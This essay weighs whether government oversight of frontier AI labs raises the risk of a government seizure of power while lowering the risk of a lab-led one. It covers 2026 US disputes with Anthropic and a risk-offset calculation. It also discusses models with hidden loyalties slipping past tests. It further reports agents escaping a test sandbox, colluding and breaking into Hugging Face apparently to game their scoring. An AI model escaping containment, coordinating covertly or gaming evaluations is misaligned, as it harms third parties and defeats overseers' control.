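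Sharing a lab's information with several bodies shifts less power to officials than giving them exclusive early use of its models or a veto that no one reviews, but only if those bodies are independent of one another. If the president can dismiss the auditors and belongs to the party that controls the congressional committee, sharing information with four bodies may protect the public no better than sharing it with one.

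### Collusion between officials and labs

Officials and lab leaders may also collude. Oversight brings them into regular contact, often in private, and gives each side something to trade. A lab can offer early use of a model without safeguards, and an official can offer quick approval, a large contract or a lax inspection. An inspector who finds a secret loyalty in a model could report it or ask to join the plot.

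If lab leaders and officials plotted a coup, they would have to win over everyone who might see the evidence to keep it secret. They might manage this if one office does all the inspecting, but it would be much harder if auditors, legislators from both parties and many of the lab's employees could see the same records. A veto that no one reviews makes such a deal easier, because the lab has to win over only one official. This reasoning is not based on a documented case of such a plot. The best-known illustration is still the fictional Oversight Council from 80,000 Hours.

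### Regulatory capture and entrenchment

Oversight can also make the largest labs more powerful. A lab might capture its regulator, so that the regulator protects the lab's interests, or costly rules might drive out smaller competitors. If either left one lab far ahead of its rivals, the risk of that lab seizing power would increase.

David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar and the chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accuses Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage. In August 2026 he called its idea of testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker quotes him predicting that models would wait in line for tests, that China would win, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

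He developed the charge in a September post, which appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like without an antitrust exemption or an approval process that replaces product liability. He also said that METR, an evaluation group Amodei had named as a suitable outside assessor, was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

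Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with Sacks, argues that the rules would exclude competitors because an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a startup cannot. It cites as precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years of regulating American aviation.

Anthropic replies that the legislation it has supported exempts smaller developers. The Decoder reports that its June framework applies only to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (calculations used in training) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Townhall considers Meta the competitor most at risk, but by its own account Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford an auditor. Amodei has also written, in a passage thezvi quotes, that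 complying with AI law should not protect a company from liability.

This seems a good answer to the objection about fixed costs, at least with those thresholds. It is less convincing about delay, since a challenger trying to catch up may need time more than money. The exemption may also shrink. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time and wants eventually to set the thresholds by capability, so smaller companies could lose the exemption just as they became serious competitors.

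Liability, which Sacks prefers, gives a company good reason to prevent its model from helping with a cyberattack. It does much less to deter a lab-led seizure of power, because a chief executive who expects to control the courts has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

Sacks's doubts about the evaluators are harder to answer. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would get most of its money from industry and consult the labs when developing its tests. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* compares this with FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerages, which Hassabis used as his model. Regulatory revenue from member firms made up $958.8 million of FINRA's $1.62 billion in operating revenue in 2024. The law professor Andrew Tuch read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only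 eighteen investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger. That might partly be because there was little misconduct to punish. But evaluators who depend on the labs for their salaries and their tests would be in a weak position to accuse a chief executive of planning a coup. Public funding would remove that dependence, but it would probably also give officials more say over who gets the jobs.

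Companies can gain this kind of influence without any regulator. Amodei mentions the East India Company and the American firms of the Gilded Age as companies that captured the state or started to behave like one. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against current regulation. The labs' existing political influence should therefore count as part of the starting risk.

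### Weak oversight

Weak oversight can increase the risk of abuse by officials without reducing the risk from labs. Suppose a law requires labs to file a risk report twice a year and lets an agency reject any report it considers inadequate, but nobody checks whether the reports are true. A chief executive who is plotting to abuse the lab's power could file a false report and have it accepted. The agency could also reject a true report from a lab that has annoyed the president, which gives officials leverage over honest labs.

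thezvi worries that tests and audits may have no teeth, since the major labs already test their models and nothing forces them to act on the results. Penalties would help if inspectors could find what matters. If they can't, tougher penalties mostly give officials a better threat. It therefore makes sense to give inspectors access to the training data before giving anyone a stronger power to punish.

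A superficial test can also make a lab-led seizure of power easier. If testers are only allowed to question a model, they may miss its secret loyalty and pass it. The armed forces may then buy it with more confidence than they would have had in an untested model.

A weak rule does less harm when officials have no discretion under it. A law that only requires labs to publish their reports will catch few plotters, but it gives no official the power to withhold approval.

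### Campaigns that backfire

A campaign for oversight can change the risks before any law passes. 80,000 Hours warns that work against power concentration may give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, provoke opposition from those who would gain from concentrated power, and start a scramble to seize power first.

A scramble for control of the labs seems the most serious of these dangers. If campaigners persuade a president that a lab's chief executive could overthrow him, they also show him that the labs are worth controlling. He might respond by appointing independent inspectors, or by putting his allies in charge of the labs. A chief executive who expects this has a reason to move faster or to make a deal with the president. The risk of giving people ideas is smaller, because Forethought has already published a detailed account of how a coup might work, and one more campaign would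 add little.

People who campaign for independent oversight may also get a different measure from the one they wanted. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Townhall reports that within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. Cabinet members usually answer to the president, so such an agency could give more power to the official these campaigners have most reason to fear.

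Staying silent about the risk of abuse also has a downside, because protections take time to build. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support these protections while nobody knows who will come out ahead. 80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language and work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, such as transparency and alignment audits. By that standard, campaigning for shared disclosure is much safer than campaigning for emergency powers.

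### Whether states can already coerce labs

A sceptic might say that none of these powers matters much, because a state can already coerce a lab through police, courts and emergency laws. A president willing to break the law can send soldiers to a data centre without an inspection statute.

If an executive can already commandeer a company by decree, a new power to block releases adds little legal authority. But an official with that authority still needs to know which model to demand. Barnett warns that if officials have no visibility into AI development, a lab could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. Someone who wants to exploit a lab must likewise know that the model exists, where the lab keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how to run it without safeguards. They also need technical staff, because soldiers can't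 do this work.

Standing access matters because it can be abused quietly, whereas a raid is public. During a raid, engineers can resign, lawyers can go to court, and legislators and generals can find out what is happening while they still have time to resist. An inspector who has come to the lab every day for two years attracts no attention. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models total around a terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. If a closed model were of similar size, a plotter might gain more from an afternoon of quiet access than from a raid.

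Oversight can give officials knowledge, staff and access that they could not quickly get by force. How much it adds depends on what the government already has. The US Commerce Department's testing centre already has technical staff and agreements with every major American lab, so a new US law would add less than the same law in a country with neither.

The objection also undermines the case for oversight as a protection against labs, because if coercion were enough, the state could stop a chief executive's plot without any oversight. But coercion alone can't reliably stop a plot, since the state may not know about it. Officials need information both to stop a lab from seizing power and to seize power themselves, though not quite the same information. An inspector looking for a plot has to know who uses the models and what went into their training, while an official who wants to exploit a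 model has to be able to run it without safeguards. An overseer can learn a great deal about a lab's conduct without gaining that ability.

### The effects compared

The directions and sizes in this table are judgements based on the reasoning above. Nobody has measured them.

| Oversight power | Effect on lab-led seizure | Effect on government-led seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Require information and share it with several independent bodies | Lowers it somewhat, if someone checks the reports | Raises it slightly, since rivals learn the same things |
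| Require information for one office only | Lowers it slightly, since that office may ignore the plot or join it | Raises it moderately, since officials know things that rivals don't |
| Test a finished model by questioning it | Changes it little, and may raise it if buyers trust a false pass | Raises it slightly |
| Inspect training data, code and usage records | Lowers it a lot, since a secret loyalty becomes harder to hide | Raises it moderately, and more if a president can appoint loyalists as inspectors |
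| Use a model before others can, exclusively | Lowers it somewhat, since defenders can repair networks first | Raises it a lot, since officials have capabilities that opponents lack |
| Block release only | Changes it little, and may raise it by prolonging the lab's exclusive use | Raises it moderately if courts can review the decision quickly, and a lot if they can't |
| Block training or internal use | Lowers it a lot, if officials know what the lab is doing | Raises it moderately if courts can review the decision quickly, and a lot if they can't |
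| Direct work through contracts | Lowers it somewhat, if buyers insist on inspection and several suppliers | Raises it moderately, and a lot if officials order AI that obeys one person |
| Control exports and chips | Lowers it slightly, by revealing unreported computing power | Raises it moderately, and more if officials can switch chips off |
| Direct work through emergency law | Lowers it a lot, since lab leaders lose control of the lab | Raises it more than any other power |

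## What US oversight of AI labs showed in 2026

The Trump administration blocked or penalised frontier labs several times in 2026, mostly under laws that Congress had written for other dangers. These actions give a rough indication of how much leverage officials have over labs and where they get it. The labs also gave the public new reasons to want outside oversight.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

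The longest dispute was over what the military may do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it that July. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in court papers, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

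Amodei said he accepted that the military, not a private firm, must make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he wanted to exclude only these broad areas of use and argued that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March 2026, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. He based the designation on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Gantt (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that officials had previously kept this label for foreign firms such as Huawei. Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets a president make companies put defence orders first.

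In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California struck down the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found "unlawful retaliation". She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026).

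The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. But they held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive, and they rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

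There was fairly little evidence for this fear. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov (the version of Claude for government customers) after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

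Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The appeal was still undecided in late November, and the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its contractors' work in the meantime.

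The judges' disagreement matters for both kinds of seizure. An army has good reason to distrust a supplier that can secretly change how its AI behaves, but an AI that refuses certain orders could also obstruct a president who is trying to stay in office illegally. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is open about the limits it enforces is not the sort of risk the law lets the Pentagon blacklist, ABC News reports. Her distinction seems right for this purpose, because the Pentagon knew what Anthropic would not allow and could have bought another model, whereas the victim of an AI with a secret loyalty gets no warning. If the majority's reading stands, a company that openly limits what its AI will do for the military risks losing the military's contractors as customers too.

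### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so the company first gave it only to selected partners. In the spring Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, but the White House refused, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal authority over the decision. He also noted that the European Union was pressing for access for its own firms, and wondered whether White House officials were concerned about security or wanted to punish the Europeans.

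In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by Bloomberg, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

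Export controls explain the suspension. Commerce lifted them on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, including Americans. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time and reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

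Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that others may still make freely. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the letter relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It is unclear whether either section authorises the licence requirement. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is an open question whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Commerce and Anthropic settled the matter privately before any court ruled on that question.

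The stated reason, which emerged afterwards, was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the partner that reported it. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said this kind of information helps defenders far more than attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

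Officials may still have acted in good faith. Mythos was powerful enough that Anthropic had restricted it, and an unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. The government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no public feud, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but warned that this process "should not become the long-term default". But only Anthropic received a formal order, and the evidence officials disclosed doesn't explain why its model needed one when others had similar abilities. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the Pentagon, so it doesn't settle what Commerce intended.

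Few people inside the government had a chance to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had written to Lutnick on 18 June, six days after the models went offline, to question what they called a significant new use of these powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

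Anthropic got its models back by making commitments. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that in his letter of 30 June he cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No statute required approval, but after 18 days without its best products, Anthropic had accepted something like it for its later models. Neither side explained what technical changes, if any, were made to the models.

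Anthropic fought the Pentagon for months but obeyed the Commerce Department within hours. Commerce had more leverage because it could prosecute the company and its order affected a product with hundreds of millions of users, while the Pentagon could only take away some customers. Anthropic also supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute, which it said Commerce had not followed.

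### Thirty days of early access

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary early access to frontier models. Its stated purpose was to protect against cyberattacks, and it gave the main roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that these agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". A lab can ask whether its model qualifies, but outsiders can't check the standard. NIST, which houses CAISSI, got only a consulting role.

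Morrison Foerster notes that the framework also lets labs work with the government to choose which trusted partners get a model early. A say in that choice could be valuable to officials even if they never use the model. If a bank or power company gets Mythos months before its competitors, it can repair its networks first, and it will probably want to stay on good terms with whoever helped choose it.

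The framework was due on 1 August. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that month that it was voluntary and invite-only, and that nobody except perhaps the companies knew what the government was evaluating. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, he also asked whether a lab that makes a false safety claim could still be liable for damage after the government had cleared it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the framework as a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published it, so the public did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped labs from sharing them with foreign governments.

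There is no public evidence that an official misused early access in 2026. But the framework is not public, so no one outside the government and the participating labs can tell whether the order's protections against misuse work.

Officials followed the order's clause against mandatory licensing only in a narrow sense, because Commerce used a different law to block Fable 5. A lab deciding whether to decline early access will have noticed that the government has other ways to delay a model's release.

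### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the following weeks, Londoño assessed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House and leading labs had released (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). He thought this voluntary path to a self-regulation standard was a positive step in many ways but left important questions open.

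The outside auditor might help expose a plot inside a lab, but a voluntary promise puts little pressure on a lab leader who wants to break it. The promise may put more pressure on a lab that has angered the president, because he can accuse the lab of breaking its word and then use some other power against it.

In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, leads it with him, according to 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale*, an Albanian summary of an Associated Press report. Michael has reportedly warned labs that do not cooperate. His remarks have reached the public debate mainly through Londoño's criticism, and a second-hand warning is weak evidence of what the Force will do. But any lab that had followed what happened to Anthropic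 in 2026 would find the warning credible, especially from a senior official in the department that had blacklisted the company.

### CAISSI's independence

CAISI is the government body best placed to find out what a frontier model can do, and the White House steadily took more control of it during 2026. In April the centre hired a former Anthropic researcher as its director. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the White House asked him to resign within days, and that some officials believed this was because of the feud with Anthropic. The Associated Press later described his departure as a dismissal. His replacement resigned after a few months.

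In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the new executive order. They also had it take down the announcement of its May testing agreements. The centre kept testing models internally. By August, Congress was asking why the centre's public reports had stopped.

The White House then moved to supervise CAISSI staff more directly. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House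 had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

There is a reasonable case for moving CAISI closer to the president. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, and some people told the Associated Press that being nearer to Trump could bring it prominence and money. Test results are also more useful if the people who decide on a release read them. But the White House could have read the results without stopping their publication. As a civilian agency, the centre used to share its findings with outside researchers, who could have noticed if officials exaggerated a danger to punish one lab or ignored a danger to protect another.

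The loss of independence could help labs as well as officials. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House might soften findings in deference to the industry. A lab whose chief executive is friendly with the president would then face weaker testing than other labs. This is worse than testing every lab strictly or every lab laxly, because the labs that get lenient treatment are the ones most likely to help the president do something he should not.

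Some labs seem to prefer an independent centre. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISSI's role and later asked for more funding for it. A company has selfish reasons to want predictable civilian testers, but here its interest coincides with the public's.

### How the labs behaved

In February Anthropic removed from its safety policy the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable, since the world may be no safer if Anthropic stops and its rivals don't. However, this reasoning applies to every lab in a close race, so a promise to pause restrains labs least when competition is fiercest. In an earlier case that Gantt mentions, seven AI companies pledged at the White House in 2023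 to test their models before releasing them, and by 2025 most had quietly retreated.

During the summer the labs also lost control of some of their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

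OpenAI was not the only lab to have a containment failure. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute among the organisations that announced serious containment failures around this time. Officials who run dangerous tests can evidently make the same mistakes as labs, which is a reason to be careful about how many agencies get powerful models to experiment with.

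The public learned of two incidents only after the Hugging Face attack. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the other was a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses them to argue that even the European reporting duty has important gaps.

Anthropic's policy change is evidence of weak self-restraint, and the break-ins are evidence of poor control over AI, but none of these events was an attempt to seize power. Anthropic changed the policy openly because it feared losing a race. In the Hugging Face case, METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. There is no sign that an executive directed the agents or that they were loyal to anyone.

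The incidents bear indirectly on the risk of a lab-led seizure of power. If OpenAI's monitoring could miss 700 agents taking part in an attack, it might also miss an executive's private project. But a chief executive who has just watched his models do something he never asked for has less reason to risk his life on a coup that depends on their obedience. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The case for outside oversight is already strong on ordinary safety grounds and doesn't depend on every incident being evidence of coup risk.

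### Cato's reading and Brookings' reading

Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that policymakers have hurried to restrain labs but set few clear limits on the government's power to punish them. He thinks this endangers constitutionally protected expression. Anthropic's case is good evidence for this, since a federal judge found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, but a month later a different court left it blacklisted. A lab's leaders might reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is safer than criticizing the government.

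In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026), a libertarian, had already suggested in July that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", the heavy licensing system that critics of regulation usually fear. The suggestion makes sense because a drug company knows what the Food and Drug Administration will ask for and can challenge a refusal, while Anthropic received a letter without reasons one evening and then negotiated in private.

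Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, worries more about the companies. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he argues that the public needs a way to ensure that labs make decisions in its interest, and that the industry's own rules can't provide this. The events of 2026 support him too. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than most of its rivals, yet it dropped its pledge when keeping it might have meant falling behind. Commercial pressure would affect a more reckless lab at least as strongly.

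Gantt draws a similar conclusion from the Pentagon dispute. He thinks it is undemocratic to rely on one company's contracts for the main limits on the government's use of AI, and he thinks such limits are easily lost. The Pentagon can look for a supplier that demands fewer limits, or Anthropic can change its mind. If Congress had banned mass surveillance with AI, neither would matter much.

Londoño and Wheeler mostly describe different dangers, and both can be right, since weak limits on officials do not make labs trustworthy and a lab's broken promises do not justify retaliation against it. They would disagree about what to do first. Someone who accepts Londoño's account will be reluctant to give the executive any new authority until the courts or Congress have limited what it already has, while someone who accepts Wheeler's will worry that the labs are meanwhile training much more powerful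 models with nobody to stop them. Events in the United States in 2026 support Londoño's view that limits should come first, at least for powers to block or punish, because officials already had enough authority to take a frontier model offline. Wheeler's case is stronger for independent inspection, which nobody in the government could provide properly by November.

### Leverage, independence and the risk of a coup

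Officials had more leverage over labs in 2026 than the written AI rules suggest, and most of it came from outside those rules. Hegseth used procurement law, and Lutnick used export law. Amazon, not CAISI's testers, told the government about the jailbreak that led to the Fable order. These events support the sceptics who say a state can already coerce a lab. They are weaker evidence that oversight itself creates the danger, because these officials could have done much the same without the testing centre.

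This also means that the United States could give inspectors more access to labs without adding much to the executive's power to threaten them. Inspectors would add to what the government knows about the labs, and in 2026 more and more of that knowledge went only to the White House. Better inspection would carry less risk if the centre published its findings again and Congress saw the unpublished ones.

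Courts were too slow to protect a lab that had to decide the same evening whether to comply. A right to appeal helps a lab only if it can stay in business until a court rules. Judge Lin's ruling came about five months after the designation, and the other case was still going in November. Commerce lifted its export controls long before either ruling.

None of this shows how likely anyone in the government is to attempt a coup. An official who sincerely fears cyberattacks would also want early access to models, close control of the testers and a way to stop a release. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that senior officials intend to use AI for a self-coup. If officials with this intention are twice as likely to bring CAISSI under the White House as officials without it, the analyst's estimate should rise to about 4% after that move. But the factor of two is invented, and 1.1 would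 be just as easy to defend. The analyst also can't double the estimate again for each new event, because several events may share one cause, such as alarm about Mythos.

The absence of a coup attempt in 2026 is even less informative. A year without an attempt would be 99% likely if the annual risk were 1%, and 99.9% likely if it were 0.1%, so one such year hardly helps to tell these risks apart. It is a still poorer guide to the risk in a future where AI does the work of soldiers and officials, which it did not do in 2026.

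The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" should raise our estimate of the risk of the government seizing power more than any other event, though not by much. A president who wanted to stay in power illegally would need AI that doesn't refuse, and the Pentagon punished a company for keeping two kinds of refusal. But it asked only for lawful uses, and every military dislikes a supplier that can veto its operations. The next evidence to look for is whether the Pentagon accepts any limit on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons from its other suppliers, and whether those suppliers still ask for one.

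## Calculating whether a measure lowers the total risk

To determine whether an oversight measure makes the public safer overall, an analyst has to compare how much it lowers one risk with how much it raises the other, using the same scale for both. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are mostly guesses, so the calculation is mainly useful for finding out which guesses the answer depends on.

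### Target risks and countervailing risks

People who regulate drugs, cars and pesticides have dealt with this problem for decades. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, collected cases in which efforts to reduce one risk to health or the environment had created another. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, distinguishes the target risk, which a regulator wants to reduce, from the countervailing risk, which the regulator's action increases. He rejects a strict "do no harm" rule because most effective treatments have side effects, but he also thinks it is a mistake to ignore those effects. He argues that regulators should try to make the fall in the target risk exceed the rise in the countervailing risk by as much as possible, after allowing for the time and money needed to assess both.

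Passenger-side airbags, for example, had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, according to 1997 US government figures that Wiener cites. They caused about one death for every five they prevented, so they were worth having unless the deaths they caused were more than five times as bad as the deaths they prevented. Disconnecting them would have protected children but put adults at greater risk. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) describes a better option, in which children ride in the rear seat and smarter airbags adjust to the person in front of them. Wiener calls a change like this "risk-superior" because it reduces both risks at once.

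Wiener also warns against counting too much as a side effect. The danger to workers who clean up toxic waste counts only if it exceeds the danger of the jobs they would otherwise have had. Likewise, powers that a president already has under emergency law are part of the baseline and shouldn't be counted as a side effect of a new measure.

Regulators can also miss side effects that fall outside their own field. In a study of New York hospitals, 72.3% of the injuries caused by medical care did not come from a doctor's error, and Wiener thinks the main cause was poor sharing of information between parts of the hospital. Similarly, staff at an agency that tests models for cyber risks may do their job well but never consider whether a president could misuse what they learn.

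### The test

The analyst chooses a country and period, such as the United States over thirty years, and lists the possible outcomes so that every future belongs to exactly one of them. A simple list has four outcomes: a lab-led seizure, a government-led seizure, a seizure by a lab and officials together, and no seizure. The analyst also needs a rule for futures with more than one seizure, such as one in which a lab's leaders take power and generals overthrow them five years later. Classifying such futures by the first seizure, for example, avoids counting them twice.

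Each outcome gets one probability without the measure, another with it, and a severity weight, which is how bad the outcome is relative to the others. No seizure has a weight of zero. The effect of the measure is then:

change in expected loss = sum, over all outcomes, of (change in probability × severity weight)

The measure helps if this number is negative. Suppose it lowers the probability of a lab-led seizure by *a*, raises the probability of a government-led seizure by *b*, and doesn't affect the chance of a joint one. If the severity weights are *L* for a lab-led seizure and *G* for a government-led one, the change in expected loss is *bG* − *aL*. This is negative when *bG* is smaller than *aL*, and dividing both sides by *aL* gives the test:

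(*b* ÷ *a*) × (*G* ÷ *L*) < 1

The first term, *b* ÷ *a*, is the offset ratio, or how much the risk from government rises for each point by which the risk from labs falls. The second is the relative severity of a government-led seizure, or how many times as bad it would be as a lab-led one. Only the ratio between the two severities matters, so the calculation doesn't require estimating either in absolute terms. Dividing 1 by the offset ratio gives the break-even severity, the relative severity at which the measure stops helping.

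A measure that lowers both the risk from labs and the risk from officials passes the test however the two risks are weighted. The same test works for a measure that restrains officials but gives labs more freedom, with labs and officials swapped.

### Two invented measures

All the numbers in this example are invented. Without any measure, the chance of a lab-led seizure over the period is 3% and the chance of a government-led one is 4%. Measure A gives oversight of the labs to the executive alone. Measure B divides oversight among several bodies that are independent of one another.

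| | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-led seizure | 3% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Government-led seizure | 4% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Total | 7% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Net fall | | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Offset ratio | | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Break-even severity | | 1.5 | 12 |

Measure A lowers the risk from labs by 1.5 points and raises the risk from government by 1 point, so its offset ratio is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The measure helps if the two kinds of seizure are equally bad. But someone who thinks a government-led seizure would be twice as bad as a lab-led one should reject it, because 0.67 × 2 is more than 1.

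Measure B lowers the risk from labs by only 1.2 points, but raises the risk from government by just 0.1. A government-led seizure would have to be more than twelve times as bad as one led by a lab for B to do net harm. People can therefore agree on B even if they disagree strongly about whether a dictator from Google or from the White House would be worse.

B is not risk-superior to A in Wiener's sense, because it protects slightly less against labs. Choosing A over B lowers the risk from labs by 0.3 points and raises the risk from government by 0.9 points. A is the better choice only if a lab-led seizure is more than three times as bad as a government-led one. An analyst who only checked whether A was better than nothing would miss this and might recommend A when B was available.

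The offset ratio also doesn't measure the size of the benefit. A rule that lowered the risk from labs by a hundredth of a point and had no other effect would have a perfect offset ratio of zero, but the benefit would hardly justify the administrative work.

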